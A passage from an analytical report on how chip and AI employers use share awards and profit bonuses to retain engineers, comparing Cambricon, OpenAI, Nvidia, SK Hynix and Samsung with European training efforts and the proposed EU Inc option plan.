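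The most useful figure would be the number of resignations just after June 2025, when the first instalment vested. Cambricon's 2026 plan gives a rough upper limit. The two earlier grants covered at most 835 different people, and at least 698 of them appear in the new plan. Subtracting the known cases leaves at most 77 people from the first grant who could have left between the end of May 2025 and July 2026. The real number is probably lower, since the new plan leaves out foreign nationals and may have left out others who still work there. But 77 departures would be about 10% a year, nearly twice the earlier rate, so Cambricon's figures don't show whether resignations jumped after vesting.

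The rise in the share price makes the figures even harder to interpret. Recipients had the right to buy shares at 49.40 yuan, and the shares traded at 1,128 yuan in late July 2026. Few would have given that right up voluntarily. An award whose value had stayed flat might have kept far fewer of them, so the low departure rates are weak evidence that the 2026 awards, priced at 750 yuan, will keep employees.

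The same rise in Cambricon's share price could have affected departures in other ways. It came with higher sales and a more secure future for the company, which would encourage people to stay even without shares. It also made Cambricon's engineers more attractive to rivals, and gave those who sold their vested shares enough money to start a company or stop working. A count of people who left isn't enough to separate these effects.

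Cambricon could use its personnel records to test whether share awards keep employees. It could compare monthly resignations before and after each vesting date, separately for people with large and small awards. The next few years will provide a good test because newcomers and earlier participants in the 2026 plan have different vesting schedules but the same employer and share price.

### When the award is underwater

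An underwater award should do less to keep employees, and the research broadly supports this. Aldatmaz and colleagues found that option grants reduced turnover only when the market had done well since the grant. Gong and colleagues found that more employees stayed until their options vested when those options were worth more.

Options normally carry no discount to the share price, so even a small fall puts them underwater. Cambricon's shares could fall by 35% from the grant-day price before its awards went underwater, so the awards should still give employees a reason to stay after a larger fall.

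Carter and Lynch (2004), in *The effect of stock option repricing on employee turnover*, compared American companies that lowered the exercise price of underwater options in 1998 with companies that had underwater options but left the price alone. Both groups' shares had fallen, so this is a fairer comparison than one with thriving companies. Carter and Lynch found little effect on executive departures. Chen nevertheless counts their study as support for the idea that options retain staff, which suggests they found a stronger effect across the whole workforce. Aboody and colleagues, whose work Chen also reviews, found no significant improvement in company performance after repricing.

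Chinese companies have had more success retaining executives. *股权激励能保留人才吗?* found that companies that withdrew a plan after their share price fell and then introduced a new one lost fewer executives than those that did not replace it. But the companies that introduced a new plan may have been more confident of recovery, which would itself have given executives a reason to stay. Still, Cambricon cannot reprice its existing awards, so a new plan is the option it has.

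### When rivals make awards too

If every chip company gives its engineers shares, a rival can offer a new award to replace the one an engineer would lose by leaving. Whether her current award still gives her a reason to stay depends largely on how long she has already waited for it to vest.

Suppose two companies each offer awards worth 1 million yuan that vest in full after three years. An engineer who has worked at one of them for two years will receive her shares in another year, but if she moves, she must wait three years for the same amount. The rival must offer something extra, such as a cash payment on joining, to make up for the two years she has already served. Once her award vests, she no longer forfeits shares by moving, and the rival's award becomes a reason to go unless her employer has given her another. Matching awards therefore discourage moves partway through the waiting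 period, but not just after vesting, when Gong and colleagues found that resignations jumped.

*On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) reports that American companies grant more options when state law makes it easier for employees to join a competitor, especially if competitors are nearby. This shows that employers believe the awards help keep people, but it also means that one company's awards may prompt others to increase theirs.

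Chinese chip companies could then end up paying more without any increase in the number of experienced engineers. Jochem and colleagues similarly found that companies that lost executives after early vesting raised the pay of the remaining executives by an average of 11%, and paid their new chief executives 32% more, compared with companies that had lost nobody. But if one company stopped making awards while its rivals continued, its engineers would have less reason to stay.

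## How employers in the United States, South Korea and Europe hold on to engineers

Leading AI and chip companies in the United States pay much of their staff's income in shares, and South Korea's two big memory chip makers give staff a share of the profits. In August, The Next Web compared how three regions respond to a shortage of engineers and concluded that China offers them ownership, America offers cash and Europe offers courses. The comparison doesn't cover South Korea, and describing the American offer as cash is misleading because it leaves out shares.

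### American pay in shares

OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in share-based pay in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI advertises base salaries of $250,000 to $445,000, so shares would make up 77% to 86% of combined salary and share pay for someone with the average award. Large awards to a few leading researchers may raise that average.

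The awards totalled 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The average across 18 other technology companies was about 6%. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* explains that the Journal compared OpenAI with those companies as they were before going public, and found its average award was 34 times as large as theirs. But investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $830 billion while it was still private, so the comparison is mostly with much smaller businesses.

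Nvidia's shares trade publicly, so its staff can sell them easily. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia reported a share-based payment expense of $4.7 billion for a workforce of about 36,000, or roughly $132,000 per employee. It put its median employee's total pay that year at about $301,000. This suggests that shares made up around two fifths of pay, although the estimate is rough because it divides an average by a median.

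The expense also understates what many employees received, because Nvidia's shares rose about sevenfold in the two years to January 2025. Shares worth $10,000 when Nvidia awarded them at the start of that period were worth about $70,000 by the end.

The Next Web bases its "cash" label on Anthropic, which it says pays the highest salaries in AI research. Anthropic's chief executive has worried publicly about people joining for the money. The company also pays in shares. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had offered to buy shares back from current and former employees with at least two years' service. They could each sell up to 20% of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million. Neither report gives the split between salary and shares in Anthropic's pay.

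In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, CNBC reported. Such sales make shares in a private company more like cash, but staff still depend on the company to arrange them and cannot choose the date or the price. Nvidia's staff can generally sell on the stock market once their shares vest, except when company rules forbid trading.

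### How an American award holds an engineer

Nvidia mostly uses restricted stock units, which are promises to give an employee shares as she continues to work there. Unlike a Cambricon engineer, she pays nothing for the shares. The units usually vest over four years in small, frequent instalments.

Suppose an engineer at an American company receives share units worth $400,000 that vest in 16 equal quarterly parts. If she resigns after 18 months, she keeps six parts and loses ten, which are worth $250,000 at the original share price, or $125,000 if the price has halved. The award therefore still gives her some reason to stay after a slump. By contrast, if Cambricon's share price halved from its grant-day level of 1,156 yuan, the shares would be worth 578 yuan, less than the 750 yuan that employees must pay for them.

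Frequent vesting gives employees less reason to stay, because they never have to wait long for one large instalment. OpenAI has weakened this incentive further for new staff by ending a six-month delay before their shares start to vest, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*. An unhappy recruit can now leave within months and keep some shares. The change makes OpenAI's offers more attractive to engineers who would have to give up unvested shares at their current employers, so it probably helps more with hiring than with retention.

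OpenAI also uses cash. In August 2025 it gave researchers and engineers one-off bonuses, some worth several million dollars, according to Calcalist. Calcalist also reports that OpenAI's share awards add to its operating losses and substantially dilute its existing shareholders. Particle News puts the planned cost of the awards at about $3 billion a year until 2030, but the 2025 awards alone came to about $6 billion. The $3 billion is more likely to be the yearly increase OpenAI expects.

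### A share of the profits in South Korea

SK Hynix, which makes memory chips for AI servers, sets aside 10% of each year's operating profit for staff bonuses. It adopted that percentage in 2021 after a dispute over bonuses, according to Kim in *SK Hynix "Pay Performance Bonuses Using 10% of Operating Profit"*. In September 2025 the company and its unions removed the limit on individual payouts and agreed to keep the formula for ten years.

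The operating profit for 2025 was 47.2 trillion won, or $32.2 billion. SK Hynix left out the profit of its subsidiary Solidigm, which makes storage products, so the bonus pool came to about 4.5 trillion won, as Asia Economy's *These Days, "SK Hynix Men" Are the Most Enviable* explains. Each employee received 2,964% of her monthly base pay. The Investor calculates that someone earning 100 million won a year would get 148.2 million, which implies monthly base pay of 5 million:

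5 million won × 29.64 = 148.2 million won

The bonus for 2026 should be several times larger. SK Hynix expects an operating profit of 250 trillion won, which would create a bonus pool of 25 trillion won for about 35,000 employees, according to *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026). That is roughly 700 million won each. Reuters calculated an average of 779 million won ($547,000) in a report carried by The Standard. Both figures are well above the roughly $290,000 that each employee would have received in July from an equal split of the CXMT founder's pledge.

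Samsung has been less generous than SK Hynix. It caps its ordinary profit bonus at 50% of annual pay, according to Digital Today, and the rate varies by division. In the payout announced in January 2026, the mobile phone business reached the 50% limit, an average of about 65 million won per person, while the home appliance business got 12%, Zum News reported. An SK Hynix employee earning 100 million won a year received a bonus about three times Samsung's ordinary maximum for the same salary.

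Samsung's unions wanted a similar formula. The memory unit's managers offered 10% of profit for three years, the unions demanded 15%, and the main union threatened an 18-day strike, according to Particle News' *SK Hynix Sets 10% Profit Pool for Bonuses*. Financial News (2026) reports that Samsung decided in May 2026 to pay a special bonus, tied to operating profit, entirely in company shares.

SK Hynix then tried to move its own bonuses into shares through a draft agreement in August that would have paid 60% in shares and 40% in cash. Production workers rejected it by 25 votes, as Jie (2026) reported in *SK hynix revises bonus deal with more cash, greater choice*. According to Edaily, the unions had objected that the company was rewriting a ten-year agreement after only one year and shifting the risk of a falling share price onto employees.

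In September, 57.08% of those voting at SK hynix accepted an equal split of bonuses between cash and shares (The Korea Times, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*, 2026). Employees can choose to take up to 100% in shares. The company will use treasury shares, which are its own shares that it already holds.

The workers' resistance is useful evidence of how staff value shares. SK Hynix had record profits and its shares had done well, yet about half of the voters rejected a deal that paid most of the bonus in shares. Employees whose salary and bonus already depend on the memory market have good reason to prefer cash. However, the production workers in this vote may think differently from chip designers, and the company's technicians and office workers had approved the 60% version.

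### How a profit bonus differs from a share award

The value of a share award depends on what investors expect the company to earn in future, so it can fall while profits are still rising, as happened with Cambricon's awards in October. Investors' disappointment would not have reduced an SK Hynix employee's cash bonus, which depends on the company's profit in a particular year.

However, a memory chip maker's profits can disappear. SK Hynix made an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and a bonus set at 10% of operating profit pays nothing in such a year. The 2026 agreement also allows the company to postpone part of wages in a loss-making year. The draft that Edaily describes limited this to 3% and required the company to repay the money as soon as business returned to normal.

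The two kinds of pay also differ in what an employee loses by leaving. An engineer who leaves forfeits unvested shares, but a rival can replace them with a single payment. Someone who leaves SK Hynix loses little of the bonus she has already earned. Under the 2025 agreement, the company paid 80% of the bonus in the first year and the rest over the next two. On a bonus of 148.2 million won, the postponed part was about 30 million won. Under the 2026 agreement, the company pays even that part sooner.

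The prospect of the next bonus keeps the engineer at her company. A rival that wants to match her expected income would have to pay her hundreds of millions of won more every year, which is harder than replacing a single award. But her reason to stay weakens as soon as she expects profits to fall. Other memory companies would probably cut their offers too, while an American AI company might not.

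SK Hynix's Korean operations had a voluntary turnover rate of 0.5% in 2025, according to Financial News' *Double-digit bonus payouts and expectations of a semiconductor boom* (2026), compared with roughly 5% a year among recipients of Cambricon's first broad grant. The bonus may be one reason so few people left SK Hynix, but South Korea also has few other memory chip makers, and Samsung's bonuses were much smaller. Many employees may also have stayed because they expected the semiconductor boom to make their jobs secure.

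A profit bonus rewards one engineer's effort no better than a small shareholding does. If her work raised operating profit by 1 billion won, the bonus pool would grow by 100 million won. Divided equally among 35,000 people, that would give her less than 3,000 won, about two dollars.

The formula also pays staff more, at shareholders' expense, when a shortage raises memory prices, even if they have worked no harder. TrendForce's *SK hynix 10% Profit-Sharing Turns Double-Edged on Record Earnings* (2026) describes the scheme as a growing cost that also helps the company keep its people. However, the cost falls automatically in a bad year, unlike the cost of higher salaries.

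### Where Europe's figure of 65,000 comes from

The Next Web puts Europe's shortage at an estimated 65,000 chip workers, a figure it credits to the European Chips Skills Academy. The academy is an EU-funded training project that began in October 2023, coordinated by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. The consultancy DECISION Etudes & Conseil writes the academy's annual reports.

The 2025 report forecast a shortfall of about 10,800 skilled workers a year, according to SEMI's *European Chips Skills Academy Publishes 2025 Skills Strategy Report* (2025). Six years of that shortfall add up to 64,800, which is probably the source of the 65,000 figure. If so, the figure is the total shortfall that would build up by about 2030, not the number of posts vacant in Europe today.

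For its first report, in 2024, the consultancy analysed data on employment, education and investment, including the number of graduates entering the industry and the chipmaking capacity companies planned to build (AENEAS's *Bridging the EU semiconductor talent gap* (2024) lists the main inputs). The 2025 report updated the forecasts and added the views of more than 130 experts. It projects that nearly 30% of the workforce will retire by 2030, while the number of relevant graduates will grow by less than 1% a year.

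Forecasts like these depend heavily on how many factories companies actually build. The 2024 report had forecast a shortage of more than 75,000 technical staff, according to SEMI's *European Chips Skills Academy Unveils Comprehensive Skills Strategy* (2024). It also predicted 271,400 job openings by 2030. Of these, 155,900 were new jobs and the rest would replace people who retire or leave, according to imec's *Tackling talent shortage*. European employers will fill many of the 271,400 openings, so the total is not a shortage, although some articles, including IO+'s *Chip talent crunch* (2026), call it one.

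The European estimate covers the whole industry, including technicians and factory staff, whereas China's shortage is mainly of experienced specialists. The Next Web is therefore wrong to describe the regions as "answering the same shortage". Training can produce the technicians Europe needs, but not specialists with ten years of chip design experience.

The United States also expects a general shortage and pays for courses. A study by McKinsey, SEMI and the National Science Foundation projected a deficit of up to 157,000 skilled chip workers by 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* (2026). Congress has given the foundation $200 million for chip training through 2027. Only about 3% of American engineering students go into the chip industry, partly because software and AI pay better.

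### Why share schemes are harder to use in Europe

European companies give employees shares, but this is hardest for young companies with staff in several countries, because each country taxes the awards differently. Some countries tax a share option before the employee has sold anything, as Ambagtsheer-Pakarinen (2026) notes in *28th Regime Moving Forward*.

Suppose an engineer at an unlisted start-up has an option to buy 1,000 shares at €10 each. She uses it when the shares are worth €50 each, a gain of €40,000 on paper. If her country taxes that gain immediately at 40%, she owes €16,000, on top of the €10,000 she paid for shares she may be unable to sell. If the start-up fails, she loses both sums. A colleague in another country might owe no tax until he sells his shares.

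Renew Europe's *EU Inc making life easier for start-ups via easier stock options rules* (2026) quotes the French MEP Pascal Canfin as saying that a French start-up cannot offer options to staff in Belgium, Spain or Poland. Canfin, who supports reform, is probably exaggerating, since most other accounts describe the rules only as fragmented and costly to follow. Even so, they may effectively prevent a small company without a legal department from offering options to staff in other countries.

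In March 2026 the European Commission proposed a new kind of company, called EU Inc, that could operate under one set of rules across the EU. These companies could offer a standard option plan, under which employees would have to wait at least 24 months before buying shares and would owe tax only when they sold them. Each country would still set its own tax rate, according to Science|Business' *EU Inc. proposal comes with a new definition of innovative start-ups*. The Commission also encouraged governments to tax the gain as a capital gain instead of employment income, which often means a lower rate.

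National governments agreed their position on 23 October and narrowed the plan. According to Matheson's *EU Inc* (2026), the common tax rules would apply only to options issued while a company has fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover of no more than €150 million. Cambricon was already above both limits in 2025. Founders complained that the restriction would hurt growing companies, cash.ch's *EU-Staaten für neue europaweite Unternehmensform* reports. A start-up that outgrew either limit would lose the common rules for new awards just as larger rivals became interested in its engineers.

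Governments were cautious partly because EU tax laws normally need every member state's agreement, but the EU Inc. proposal needs only a large majority. The Czech finance ministry wanted a unanimous vote on the tax rules but eventually gave way, according to Centrum.cz's *Návrh EU Inc. měl usnadnit podnikání napříč Evropou. Státy ho ale osekaly*. The governments attached a statement that the vote sets no precedent for other tax laws.

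The proposal then stalled in the European Parliament. Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported in late October that political parties and trade unions feared companies could use the new form to weaken workers' rights. They are mainly concerned about workers' representation on company boards, and less about share options. Mondaq's *EU Connect Snippet* says a draft report in the Parliament would expand employee ownership by letting companies issue shares to staff directly.

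Negotiations with governments cannot begin until the Parliament adopts its position. The governments also want 21 months between the law's entry into force and its application. With that delay, even if the law entered into force in January 2027, companies could not use the plan until October 2028, and the first employees could not buy shares until October 2030. National reforms may come sooner. Elvinger Hoss' *Luxembourg introduces draft law on the tax treatment of employee stock options* describes the Luxembourg government's July 2026 proposal for favourable tax treatment of options at young innovative companies.

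### Risk, length of the tie and who pays

The table compares the main kinds of pay. The European row describes the proposed option plan, which no company can use yet.

| System | What the employee risks | How long the tie lasts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon's 2026 award | No gain if the share price is below 750 yuan or revenue misses the trigger | Up to three or four years | Shareholders, through dilution |
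| Nvidia's stock units | A smaller gain if the share price falls | Usually four years, in small parts | Shareholders, through dilution |
| SK Hynix's profit bonus | No bonus in a loss-making year; half of any bonus is in shares | Until the next bonus, under a ten-year formula | Shareholders, through lower profit |
| Proposed EU options | No gain if the share price is below the fixed price | At least two years before employees can buy | Shareholders, through dilution; governments wait longer for tax |

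Nvidia and Cambricon must keep granting shares to give engineers a continuing reason to stay, while SK Hynix has promised a formula under which the amount paid depends on profits.

Training does not tie engineers to an employer this way, because graduates can take their skills to any company, including one abroad. Taxpayers usually pay much of the cost. The Dutch government, for example, will spend €150 million from 2027 to 2031 on technical education in seven countries, including India, Vietnam and Egypt, partly to supply its chip industry with workers. Dutch companies will still have to persuade those graduates to move to the Netherlands and stay there.
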